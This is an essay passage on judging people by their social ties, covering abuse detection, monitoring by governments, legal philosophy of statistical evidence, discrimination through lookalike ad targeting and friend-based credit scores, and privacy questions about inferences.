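Research on online abuse raises the same problem at much lower stakes. Twitter's engineers got mixed results when they added an author's vector to a program that detected offensive tweets. Mishra, Del Tredici, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2018), in *Author Profiling for Abuse Detection*, had already built a detector based on the same idea. They argued that hateful posts tend to come from people who share stereotypes and form communities, a pattern that programs ignore when they read only the text.

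They drew a network of who followed whom among the users behind about 16,000 tweets, learned a vector for each user from random walks on that network, and combined the vectors with features of the text. The combination classified the tweets significantly better than the best existing methods.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer pointed out in 2019 that a few people had written most of the abuse in the collection the tweets came from. A program that learns about authors can do well on such data partly by recognising a handful of accounts. The improvement might be much smaller on a platform with millions of abusers who are mostly unconnected.

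Better accuracy would not answer the fairness objection either. Suppose Ana and a stranger post the same rude joke, and the detector removes only Ana's because several accounts she follows are abusive. She could reasonably say that whether her post broke the rules shouldn't depend on whom she follows. A defender of the detector could reply that the same slur can be an insult in one community and a joke among friends in another, so knowing the author's community could protect people as well as expose them. But the platform would still be using the accounts Ana follows to decide what she meant.

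In 2021, three of the four researchers published a position paper on ethics and explainability. They still thought that information about users and communities could help detect abuse and explain a program's decisions, but they described ethical problems with using it that future research should address.

### Monitoring by governments

Recent official plans in the United States to monitor social media focus more on what people write than on whom they know, but the same data often includes their ties. *Stop the Chill* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes law enforcement using likes, comments, follows and tags to infer people's political values. The group wants Congress to restrict such monitoring.

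In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, invited companies to bid for contracts to monitor "social media sentiment" with AI. That year the State Department also announced that it would use AI to examine foreign students' accounts. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites a 2021 case in which the US Postal Service tracked posts about protests on sites popular with the right.

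ICE also uses Palantir's software to find immigrants. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler argues that buying data and tools from contractors lets agencies do things that would otherwise require a warrant.

These cases show that agencies collect material from which they could infer ties and opinions, but not how often an agency has refused a visa or detained someone because of a friend or an account they followed. Even without knowing how often this happens, a student who thinks he could lose his visa for following a protest group may stop following it, whether or not any official is looking. *Healy v. James* protects students from losing their rights because of an association, but it can't help a student who has already given up the association.

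### The argument against judging people by their ties

The objection to guilt by association can be put as a short argument:

1. Blaming a person requires individual evidence, which depends on what this person did or is.
2. The traits of her friends are only statistical evidence about her.
3. Therefore, the traits of her friends can't justify blaming her.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but philosophers have disputed both. The first is surprising because it rules out some evidence that seems very strong. People who accept it usually do so because of two imaginary cases.

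In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid and the rest climbed over the fence. There were no tickets, and nobody can say who paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, and civil courts in the English-speaking world usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet it seems plainly unjust to make him pay. On the same evidence, the organisers could win against each of the other 999 and collect 1,000 payments, 499 of them from people who had already paid.

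People are reluctant to convict on statistics alone even when guilt is very probable. In a 1979 example from Charles Nesson, a law professor at Harvard, a witness sees 25 prisoners in a yard but is too far away to tell them apart. One hides in a shed while the other 24 kill a guard, and afterwards he rejoins them. Any prisoner chosen at random is 96% likely to be a killer, but few people think a jury should convict him on that evidence alone. Yet juries do convict on the testimony of a single eyewitness, who may well be less than 96% reliable.

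The same case can arise from social ties. Suppose Ana sings in a choir with 25 members. A passer-by saw 24 of them wreck the party B office while the other one stood across the street, but couldn't tell who was who. Ana's membership makes it 96% likely that she took part. If she was the one across the street, a court that fined her would be punishing her for her ties to the other members.

The police would still be right to question all 25. The evidence is too weak to justify blame, but it is a good reason to look for more, and questioning gives Ana a chance to produce evidence of her own. This suggests that suspicion from ties is easiest to justify when it is brief, does the person little harm and leads to better evidence. Chicago's scores stayed in police databases for years, and many were not updated between August 2016 and January 2019. A strike on a person's home leaves no time to gather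 better evidence.

### What makes evidence individual

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, proposed in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the missing element is a causal connection between the evidence and the fact it is meant to prove. In her example, a taxi runs a driver off the road at night, and six in ten of the town's taxis belong to Red Cab. That share would be the same whichever company's taxi was there. But if a witness says the taxi was red, she says so partly because it was red. Thomson thought that without such a connection, a correct verdict would be a matter of luck.

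This test clearly excludes the evidence about the choir, because Ana's joining in did not cause her to be a member. It is less clear whether the test excludes the evidence about her eight friends who support party A. If she and her friends influenced each other, or the same events swayed them all, their politics are causally linked to hers. But she may have joined a group of people who already agreed with each other, and kept her own opinions.

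Friends can affect each other, and a tie may be a trace of that, so the second premise is too simple if it means that friends are like strangers who happened to sit in the same stadium. But a causal link between a tie and Ana's politics does not causally link the tie to the wrecked office. Someone who blames her for the damage needs evidence that would be explained by her taking part, such as her fingerprints or a message she sent that night.

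David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), ask whether we would still believe an accusation if it were false. If we wouldn't, the belief is sensitive to the truth. The witness would probably not have said that the taxi was red if it had been green. But if the rodeo spectator had paid, there would still have been 499 paid admissions for 1,000 spectators, and we would still think it 50.1% likely that he hadn't paid.

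Friends' labels do badly on this test. If Ana supported party B, most of her eight friends would probably still list party A, unless she had influenced them. Zaidan's phone records also fail it, because his movements would have looked the same if he had been only a journalist, as he says he was.

DNA evidence shows why the word "statistical" can mislead. An expert may tell a jury that only one person in a billion would match a bloodstain by chance. That figure is a statistic, but it describes how strongly the evidence depends on what this defendant did. If the defendant had not left the blood, the match would almost certainly not have occurred.

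Enoch and his colleagues think that courts should care about sensitivity because of its effect on people's behaviour, not for its own sake. If courts punished spectators because of the proportion of gatecrashers, a spectator would face the same risk whether he paid or not, so paying would gain him nothing. Likewise, if the police suspect people because of their friends' offences, keeping the law protects a person less than it should. She can lower the remaining risk only by dropping her friends, which is the effect that the justices in *Healy* wanted to prevent.

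### Is all evidence statistical?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejects the distinction behind the argument. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argues that evidence that seems to be about an individual also depends on generalisations. A jury believes an eyewitness because people who see something at close range in good light are usually right about it. It believes fingerprints because experts have compared a great many of them. On this view, the jury uses statistics about witnesses to convict a man much as the platform uses statistics about friends to guess Ana's party, except that the jury's statistics are unstated.

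If Schauer is right, evidence from friends' traits differs from other evidence only in strength, so a very good predictor could be a better basis for judgement than a poor witness. Courts that relied on witnesses who are right 70% of the time but refused a calibrated score of 96% would convict more innocent people because of a feeling about what counts as individual evidence.

Schauer is surely right that all evidence relies on generalisations, but a generalisation about witnesses and one about friends are applied to different things. A generalisation about witnesses helps a jury interpret testimony, which the event itself caused. One about friends replaces any such trace of the event with facts about other people. Thomson's test and the test of sensitivity both survive Schauer's argument, because even if all evidence is probabilistic, we can still ask whether it would have been different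 if Ana had acted differently.

Another difference is that Ana belongs to many groups, and the estimate of her politics depends on which one is used. Judging by her friends, she probably supports party A. Judging by her colleagues, she might support party B, and judging by people with her taste in music, she might support neither. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and whoever accuses Ana can choose the group. Schauer could answer that the same problem arises with witnesses, since a jury can compare a witness with all witnesses, with short-sighted ones or with those who have a grudge. That is true, but lawyers in a trial argue about these comparisons in public. Ana can't dispute a comparison with her contacts if she doesn't know that somebody has made one.

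Schauer's objection therefore succeeds against the first premise if that premise requires evidence free of any statistics. A weaker premise, that blaming a person requires some evidence that depends on her own conduct, seems more defensible. The eight labels don't provide such evidence, and adding more friends wouldn't change that.

### Does it matter that people choose their friends?

Ana more or less chose her friends, but not her age or her parents, so her ties might seem to be evidence about her in a way that traits from birth are not. People do learn about each other this way. Someone who spends every weekend with people who boast about smashing windows has shown something about what he will tolerate.

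The difference is smaller than it looks, because people mostly choose their ties from among those they happen to meet, as the students in Rice's residential colleges did. Some ties involve no choice at all. Nobody chooses a brother, and Ana doesn't choose to be in the phone of someone who once bought a sofa from her. In Chicago, the police created the ties by arresting people together.

Choosing a friend also doesn't mean choosing everything about him. A man arrested with a friend in 2009, for example, did not choose the friend's murder in 2012.

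The distinction the justices drew in *Scales* fits these cases better than one between chosen and unchosen ties. Membership could count against a person when he was active, knew what the organisation was planning and intended to help. A choice made with that knowledge and purpose is part of what the person did. Records of ties rarely include what a person knew or intended. The platform can learn from them that Ana knows eight supporters of party A, but not what she knew about any plans they had, or whether she tried to dissuade them.

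People's ability to choose their ties is also a reason not to hold those ties against them. In the United States, people have a constitutional right to associate with others for political purposes, and anyone who holds their ties against them penalizes them for using it. Suspicion based on age can't deter anyone from being that age, but suspicion based on ties can deter a person from answering a call from a cousin who has joined the wrong group.

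### Do higher stakes require more evidence?

Most people would let a campaign send Ana a leaflet because of her friends and would not let a court fine her. A simple calculation explains part of this. Suppose that acting on a correct guess does an amount of good *b*, and acting on a wrong one does an amount of harm *h*. If *p* is the probability that the guess is right, acting does more good than harm on average when

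*p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*)

If a well-aimed leaflet is worth four times what a wasted one costs, the campaign should send it whenever *p* is above 1/5, or 20%. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes *h* ten times *b*, so a court should convict only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%.

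The platform's 99% estimate for Ana, which treated her ten friends as independent votes, would pass even this test if it were correct, and so would the 96% for each of Nesson's prisoners. A threshold can't explain why convicting the prisoners seems wrong, since a jury may convict a defendant who faces the same stakes on the word of a less reliable witness. Stakes affect how much evidence somebody needs, but they don't seem to be the whole reason for wanting individual evidence.

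Some philosophers think that moral stakes affect what we may believe as well as what we may do, a view called moral encroachment. Rima Basu, who is mainly concerned with racist beliefs, argues in *Radical Moral Encroachment* (2019) that the evidence needed to justify a belief can rise with the moral risk of being wrong about someone. On her view, a person who assumes that a black guest at a club is a waiter, because most black people there are waiters, may wrong the guest just by believing it. By the same reasoning, an officer who believes that everyone on Chicago's list is in a gang may already have wronged the 84% who were not confirmed members.

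Critics reply that if 95% of the black people at the club are waiters, one should be 95% confident that the guest is a waiter, whatever is at stake, and that morality should govern how one treats him. Renée Jorgensen's version of the view avoids much of this objection. In *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), published under the name Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, she distinguishes being confident in a claim from accepting it, which means ignoring the alternative in later reasoning. A person can be 95% confident that the guest is a waiter and still keep in mind that he may not be. Given the harm a mistake would do to the guest, she argues, a statistic about his group isn't enough to justify ignoring that possibility.

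Her distinction applies well to databases. An official who enters "84% likely to support party A" records a degree of confidence, while one who enters only "Party A" accepts the guess, and the next official to read it won't see that 16% of such people don't support the party. Something like this happened in Chicago, where officers took a risk score as a fact about gang membership, and perhaps with Zaidan, whose slide lists his supposed membership of al-Qaeda as plainly as his employer.

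Keeping the probability in the record would help only if the people who use it treat a weak suspicion differently from a strong one. It also doesn't account for how the same error can recur. If ten agencies each suspect Zaidan with 10% confidence because of his contacts, and each only searches his luggage, each may be able to justify its own small intrusion. But he would be searched ten times for doing his job, and no agency would have learned anything about him that the others had not already assumed.

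## Unequal treatment through associates and lookalikes

A person can miss an opportunity because of her ties even if nobody suspects her of anything. Suppose a landlord wants more tenants like the ones he has. He gives their email addresses to a platform Ana uses and asks it to show his advertisement to similar people. Ana doesn't resemble them, so she never sees the advertisement and doesn't find out about the flat. If the people who miss the advertisement mostly belong to one ethnic group, the landlord and the platform may be discriminating illegally, even if neither knows anybody's ethnicity.

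### Direct discrimination, proxies and association

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a trait that the law protects. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act protects race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status, which mostly means having children. Political party isn't on the list, so the Act wouldn't stop the landlord from hiding his advertisement from supporters of party A.

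Discrimination by proxy relies on something correlated with the trait, such as a postcode or a surname. A landlord who rejects every applicant from a mostly black district may be using the postcode to hide a rule about race, or he may only have noticed that tenants from there paid late. American lawyers call the deliberate version disparate treatment, and use disparate impact for cases where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

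Discrimination by association happens when someone treats a person worse because of another person's trait, or because of a trait they wrongly think the person has. For example, a landlord might turn away a white woman because her husband is black, or because he mistakenly thinks she is black.

A system that sorts people by their friends can do both of these things without any record of ethnicity. Suppose a platform has two equally large ethnic groups, X and Y, and 80% of each person's friends belong to that person's own group. The landlord's tenants are 90% X. If the platform shows his advertisement to randomly chosen friends of the tenants, 74% of the audience will belong to X (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A member of Y is about a third as likely as a member of X to see it, so friendship has served as a proxy for ethnicity. A member of X whose friends nearly all belong to Y probably doesn't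 know any of the tenants, so she also misses the advertisement because of her friends' ethnicity.

### Finding more people like the ones on a list

Facebook sold advertisers a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser uploaded a list of names, email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matched to accounts. The advertiser then chose a country and a share of its population, from 1% to 10%, and Facebook selected that many users who had "common qualities" with the people on the list. One way to find such users would be to compare their embeddings with those of the people on the list.

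In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents keep protected groups from seeing housing advertisements. Facebook settled in March 2019 and built a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. The tool ignored a user's age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and "interested in" field, but still looked for similar online behaviour.

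Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made the audiences less skewed. They drew lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, which include each voter's sex and age and, in North Carolina, race. They used each tool to build one audience from each list, then targeted both audiences with the same advertisement for Google's search page.

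When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the Lookalike audience and 91.2% through the Special Ad audience. For a list of men, the figures were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. Either tool produced audiences with an average age of about 22 from a list of people aged 18 to 24. So deleting the age and gender fields removed very little of Facebook's information about age and gender.

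Facebook doesn't report the race or politics of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers measured these indirectly. They uploaded much larger lists of voters whose race or party they knew. Facebook estimates how many people an advertisement can reach, and the researchers checked how far this estimate fell when they excluded each list from an audience. They used the drop to estimate what share of the list was in the audience.

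| Source list | Tool | Share of the same group included | Share of the other group included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% |
| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% |
| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% |
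| Republicans | Special Ad | 47.0% | 25.0% |

The modified tool did not reduce the racial skew in this test. The Special Ad audience built from black voters contained black voters at about five times the rate of white voters, compared with nearly four times for the Lookalike audience. When the researchers repeated the race test with 20 separate lists of each kind, the Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed, but the gap remained. The political skew was smaller, with ratios between 1.6 and 1.9. Most people in these audiences were on none of the large lists, and nobody outside Facebook knows their race or party, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the results on race suggestive rather than conclusive.

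They also simulated an employer that wanted applicants like its current staff. They chose Facebook itself, whose employees had email addresses ending in @fb.com. They generated every combination of two to five letters before that ending, more than 12 million addresses, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. They then showed a job advertisement to a Special Ad audience built from these employees and to another built from random American phone numbers. Men made up 88% of the people who saw it in the first audience and 54% in the second. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% and 15% of the two groups, respectively. An employer could easily have used this tool in good faith, believing that it prevented discrimination.

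Facebook did remove the fields, so Sapiezynski and colleagues don't accuse it of breaking its 2019 agreement. But hundreds of ordinary facts, each weakly related to sex or race, can replace the missing field when a program combines them. The researchers therefore criticised a rule that the US housing department proposed in 2019, which would have protected a company from a disparate-impact claim if its model didn't rely on protected traits or close substitutes for them. A model could pass that test without any single input being a close substitute, and still produce a heavily skewed audience. *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* reaches a similar conclusion about the options advertisers select by hand, and argues that regulators should look at who ends up in the audience instead of at the attributes an advertiser used.

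Even a balanced audience didn't guarantee balanced delivery. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran job advertisements to the audience built from random phone numbers. Women made up 72% of the people who saw the advertisement for supermarket jobs, and men made up 66% of those who saw the one for jobs in artificial intelligence. Facebook had chosen who saw each advertisement by judging who was likely to find it relevant.

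### The settlement with Meta

The US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022 over housing advertisements. It objected to the targeting tools and to the way Meta chose who saw an advertisement. It alleged disparate impact, and also disparate treatment on the grounds that Meta classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on them. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day.

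Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It had to withdraw Special Ad Audiences and Lookalike Audiences for housing advertisements by the end of 2022. According to Engadget's *Meta settles US lawsuit over housing discrimination*, Meta also retired Special Ad Audiences for credit and job advertisements.

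The agreement also required a new program, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), to correct skewed delivery. For each advertisement, the VRS compares the people who have seen it with the people the advertiser made eligible to see it. If men and women each receive half of the advertisements shown to the eligible audience, but women receive 60% of the showings of this one, the variance is

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

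or 10%. The VRS then changes the amounts that Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf, to win more showings to the group that is getting too few or fewer to the other. For 91.7% of the housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10%. For race, the target was 81%.

The VRS measures an ad's delivery against its eligible audience, so it can't correct a skew introduced by the advertiser's targeting. If the eligible audience were 88% men, as the one built from Facebook's employees roughly was, the VRS's target would also be about 88% men. Ending the lookalike tools was therefore a separate and necessary step.

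To measure variance by race, Meta has to guess its users' race, which it does from their surnames and ZIP codes. The guesses work because people of the same race often live near one another and share surnames. Meta thus detects the problem with the same kind of inference that caused it, though it agreed to use the guesses only in aggregate.

The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports by an outside reviewer up to December 2024. Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the figures the reviewer works from. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of the VRS. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads to North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex, and marked one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on. None of the ads was about housing, because Meta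 can reject housing ads that aren't marked.

Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the mix that Meta was aiming for, so they estimated it by averaging the advertisements with the VRS on, which were bound to lie fairly close to their own average. The test does show that the VRS changed delivery a good deal and made it more uniform, but it can't show that the VRS brought delivery closer to Meta's target mix.

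Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit advertisements, where it seemed to have much less effect than on housing advertisements. Without the VRS, 60% to 65% of the showings of a hair product advertisement went to black users. That share fell to 43% to 44% when the researchers marked the advertisement as housing, but only to 55% to 60% when they marked it as employment or credit. They tested only one advertisement, repeated on three audiences.

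With the VRS on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair product, the VRS made delivery more equal partly by showing the advertisement to fewer people in both groups. When Imana and colleagues instead split an advertiser's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

The terms count showings rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. They also give small and large advertisements equal weight. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues don't claim that it does. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi,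 2025) adds that the VRS covers only race and gender, leaving out disability, national origin and combinations of traits.

The Justice Department said court oversight would run through 27 June 2026. Meta is not required to keep the VRS after the agreement ends.

### Credit limits and other people's debts

In October 2008, American Express sent a letter lowering the credit limit of Kevin Johnson, who ran a marketing firm in Atlanta. One reason was that other customers who had used their cards where he shopped were late in paying. The New York Times' *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (2009) quotes a similar letter to another customer, in which the company wrote that people who used the same shops "have a poor repayment history with American Express".

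The company wouldn't tell Johnson which shops it meant, so he published the names of every business he had used, hoping other customers would compare lists. In January 2009, after news reports, American Express stopped the practice. *'GMA' Gets Answers* (Cuomo and Shaylor, 2009) reports that the company admitted "shopping patterns" had contributed to some cuts but said it had never kept a blacklist of shops. That may well be true, but a model that compares whole patterns of spending doesn't need a list to lower the limit of a customer like Johnson because he resembles people who pay late.

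Suppose that 4% of all cardholders fall behind on their payments, but 10% of those who shop at a certain discount store do. Shopping there is then a real warning sign, but 90% of the store's customers still pay on time. Some will be shopping there to save money, and Robert Manning, a critic of the industry, told The New York Times that the company risked discouraging such prudence. Cutting a customer's credit limit can also lower their credit score with other lenders, even if they spend no more than before, because scores depend partly on the share of available credit a person uses.

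Customers of a discount store aren't a protected group. But if they were mostly black, a lending rule that penalized shopping there could be a proxy for race, and a white customer who lost credit because of it would have lost it by association.

Some lenders judge applicants by their friends instead of by fellow shoppers. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) describes Lenddo, a firm that asked loan applicants for permission to scan their social media accounts and reportedly scored them partly on who their friends were. The paper also gives a mathematical model of how such scores would work. In the model, the lender can't see a person's true creditworthiness, only a noisy record of it, *y*, with precision *c*. Two people who meet are more likely to become friends the more alike they are. The chance is 61% if their creditworthiness differs by one unit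 and 14% if it differs by two.

Friends' records are then evidence about the applicant, but weaker evidence than her own, because a friend's creditworthiness differs from hers. For an applicant with *n* friends, the lender's best estimate is

score = (*cy* + *k* × the sum of her friends' records) / (*c* + *kn*), where *k* = *c*/(*c* + 1)

and the bottom line, *c* + *kn*, is the precision of the estimate. If *c* is 1 and the applicant has ten friends, her own record gets a sixth of the weight and her friends' records together get the other five-sixths. Suppose her own record is good, at +1, and her friends' records average −1. Her score is −0.67. Another applicant with the same record, whose friends average +1, scores +1. Under the model's simple rule for setting interest rates, the first applicant pays about five times the rate of the second, although they have handled money equally well.

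The model doesn't include race, but it is easy to add. Suppose that black applicants' records average one point lower than white applicants', perhaps because of past discrimination, and that 80% of people's friends are of their own race. If a black and a white applicant both have records exactly midway between the two averages, their friends' records will average −0.3 and +0.3 from that point, and their scores will be −0.25 and +0.25. The black applicant would pay about 65% more interest, even though the lender never asked about race.

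### Lending to people with no record

The case for such scores is strongest for people with no credit history. INFORMS's *No credit history New study says no problem* (2016), the journal publisher's summary of the study, points out that hundreds of millions of people in poorer countries can't get credit, and says that data from social networks make more of it available. When *c* is 1, the formula gives a person's own record a precision of 1 and the records of ten friends a combined precision of 5. In the model, a lender with only the records of an applicant's ten friends would therefore know more about her than one with only her own record.

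A network score can only help someone whom every lender would otherwise refuse, but it can hurt someone with a good record of her own. This suggests that a lender who wants to widen access could use friends' records only for people who have no record themselves.

The evidence is a theorem about an idealised population, not repayment data. Wei and colleagues assume that friends are alike in creditworthiness and that each friend provides independent evidence. If friends are less alike than they assume, or if all ten lost their jobs when the same factory closed, ten friends provide a precision well below 5. Lenddo and similar firms say they reach people who would otherwise struggle to borrow, but they have a commercial interest in that claim.

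Wei and colleagues also model what happens once people know that their friends affect their scores. In the model, everyone becomes choosier about befriending people with worse credit than their own. Friendship needs both people to agree, so people end up with fewer friends, those friends are more like them, and people with poor credit become more isolated.

This can make the scores more or less precise. Suppose people become choosy enough to have a third fewer friends. If the lender's records are poor (*c* = 1), the precision of an average score falls from 6 to about 5.6, because the lender loses several clues. If the records are good (*c* = 4), it rises from 12 to 13.6, because each remaining friend is a closer match. A lender with good records might therefore get better scores from a system that divides its customers into separate circles.

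In a second version of the model, people are either good or bad risks. The bad risks start to avoid one another, because each makes the other look worse. Wei and colleagues see a possible benefit, since the threat of losing friends could push people to improve their finances. But where people befriend others like themselves, having many friends who make little effort weakens a person's own motive to try. These results are theoretical, and people may not drop their friends to get a cheaper loan.

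### Coleman and CHEZ

European courts have ruled that a person can suffer discrimination because of somebody else's trait. Sharon Coleman was a secretary at a London law firm and the main carer for her disabled son. She said the firm refused her the flexibility it gave to parents of non-disabled children and called her lazy when she asked for time off to look after him. The firm argued that the EU's directive on equal treatment at work didn't protect her because she wasn't disabled herself. In *Coleman v Attridge Law* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it did, and that treating a worker worse because of her child's disability is direct discrimination.

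The same court went further in a case from Bulgaria, *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company put its meters on pylons about six metres up, too high to read, in a mostly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa. In other districts it put them less than two metres up. The company said it was preventing tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the mostly Roma district, complained, although she wasn't Roma.

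The court held that the EU's directive on racial equality protected her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but noted that the company had treated everyone in the district alike, whether or not anyone had tampered with their meter. The company had relied on neighbours' supposed conduct instead of evidence about each customer, as American Express had relied on other shoppers' debts.

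Wachter (2019), in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, argues that discrimination by association should also cover affinity profiling, which means grouping people by their apparent interests. If a platform treats someone significantly worse because it associates her with a protected group, Wachter argues, she should have a claim whether or not she belongs to the group. This would apply even if the platform never classified anyone as gay, only as interested in topics that many gay people like.

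This would let a gay man complain without revealing that he is gay, and would also let a straight man complain if the platform had wrongly grouped him with gay users. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Wachter works, gives the example of a person with many LGBTQ+ friends on Facebook who doesn't realise that advertisers can infer a sexual orientation from those friendships, rightly or wrongly, and exclude the person on that basis.

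*Coleman* and *CHEZ* support this reading, since neither woman had the trait in question, but they don't settle every case. The directive in *Coleman*, which also covers sexual orientation, applies only to work, whereas the one in *CHEZ* also covers goods and services. A person who misses a job advertisement because of her gay friends therefore has a better argument than one who misses an advertisement for a flat for the same reason. A platform may also be able to justify a practice that discriminates only indirectly by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose and goes no further than necessary.

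A bigger difficulty is that people rarely know how a platform has grouped them. Nikolova could compare the meters in her own district with those elsewhere, and Coleman could see how the firm treated other parents, but a woman who never sees an advertisement has nothing to compare. Even the American Express customers, who received a letter, couldn't find out which shops had counted against them. Wachter warns that this secrecy could make discrimination very hard to prove. Researchers studying Facebook avoided this problem only by buying advertisements and building the audiences themselves, which an ordinary user has no reason to do.

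A program can also group people by a shared pattern of purchases or position in an embedding, and the group may not correspond to any race, religion or other protected trait. Wachter points out that neither data protection law nor discrimination law covers such groups. If a lender turned Ana down because she resembled people who pay late, and those people had nothing else in common, she could be treated as badly as Johnson was without being able to claim discrimination.

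## Is an inference an invasion of privacy?

Suppose the platform has only stored "84% likely to support party A" beside Ana's email address, and nobody has refused her a flat, questioned her or even sent her a leaflet. She might still feel that the platform has pried into something she chose to keep to herself.

The platform could reply that it took nothing from Ana. Her friends chose to state their politics on their own profiles, and the platform guessed hers from how often friends agree. If nobody did anything wrong at any step, it is hard to see how the result could wrong her.

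Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the rule behind this reply, which he calls the Inference Principle. Under this principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anybody's right to privacy. In one example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim trains a program on public data, learns that owners of that type of truck mostly vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones would rather Tim didn't know, but Mainz thinks Tim has respected Jones's rights because each step was legitimate. Mainz also cites Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote that looking at or listening to a man can violate his right to privacy but "simply knowing something about him" can't.

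The principle protects Ana's platform only if the platform legitimately obtained all the information it used. Mainz concedes that companies have obtained much personal information illegitimately, and he doesn't claim that his principle excuses what they infer from it.

### Mary the smoker

The best-known argument that a guess from general facts does not harm privacy comes from computer science. In a parable by Dwork (2011), a study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of Mary, who smokes. Her premiums would have risen whether or not her data were in the study, so Dwork concludes that the finding harmed her, rather than her taking part. The finding also helped Mary by leading her to join a programme to stop smoking.

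This distinction is the basis of differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise by whoever holds the data that letting them use yours will not affect you. To keep the promise, the holder adds random noise, so that every possible result is almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Formally, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

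Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*]

Here *M* is the procedure that produces the result, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection but less accurate results. If ε is 0.1, *e*^ε is about 1.11. Suppose that, without Mary's record, there is a 10% chance that the study's result will lead her insurer to charge more. With her record, the chance is at most about 11%.

Differential privacy does rule out some data releases that look harmless. Dwork and Roth imagine someone who asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named Mr X have it. Both answers cover large groups, but the difference between them reveals whether Mr X has the trait. That difference depends on his record, whereas Mary's premium doesn't depend on hers.

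This became a practical dispute in 2021, after Kenny and colleagues tested the US Census Bureau's new differentially private system by guessing the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their surnames and addresses. The guesses were as accurate as those made with the 2010 data, and the researchers concluded that the system might not protect everybody's privacy. Ten specialists, including Dwork and Roth, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) that the system should hide people's individual census answers and still let researchers learn how names and places relate to ethnicity. They argued that to call such learning a breach is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

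They also argued that such a prediction isn't about the individual, because it would change if she moved house or changed her name. This is less convincing, since a doctor's diagnosis would change with a different blood test result and is still about the patient. Their stronger point is that people could learn very little about human beings in general if every fact that applied to somebody outside the study counted as a breach of that person's privacy.

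### Is a friend's data more like the study or more like a leak?

To guess Ana's party, the platform has to know how often friends agree about politics. Like the finding about smoking, this rate comes from a great many people and would be nearly the same without any one of them. But the platform also has to know who Ana's friends are and which party each of them lists. These facts correspond to the fact that Mary smokes. An insurer usually learns that by asking the customer, but Ana's platform got its facts from other people.

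Each friend also affects the estimate much more than one patient affects the result of a large study. Suppose Ana had only three friends, two in party A and one in party B, on a platform where the parties are equally popular and friends agree 70% of the time. She would have a 70% chance of supporting party A. If one of the two friends in party A left the platform, the estimate would fall to 50%.

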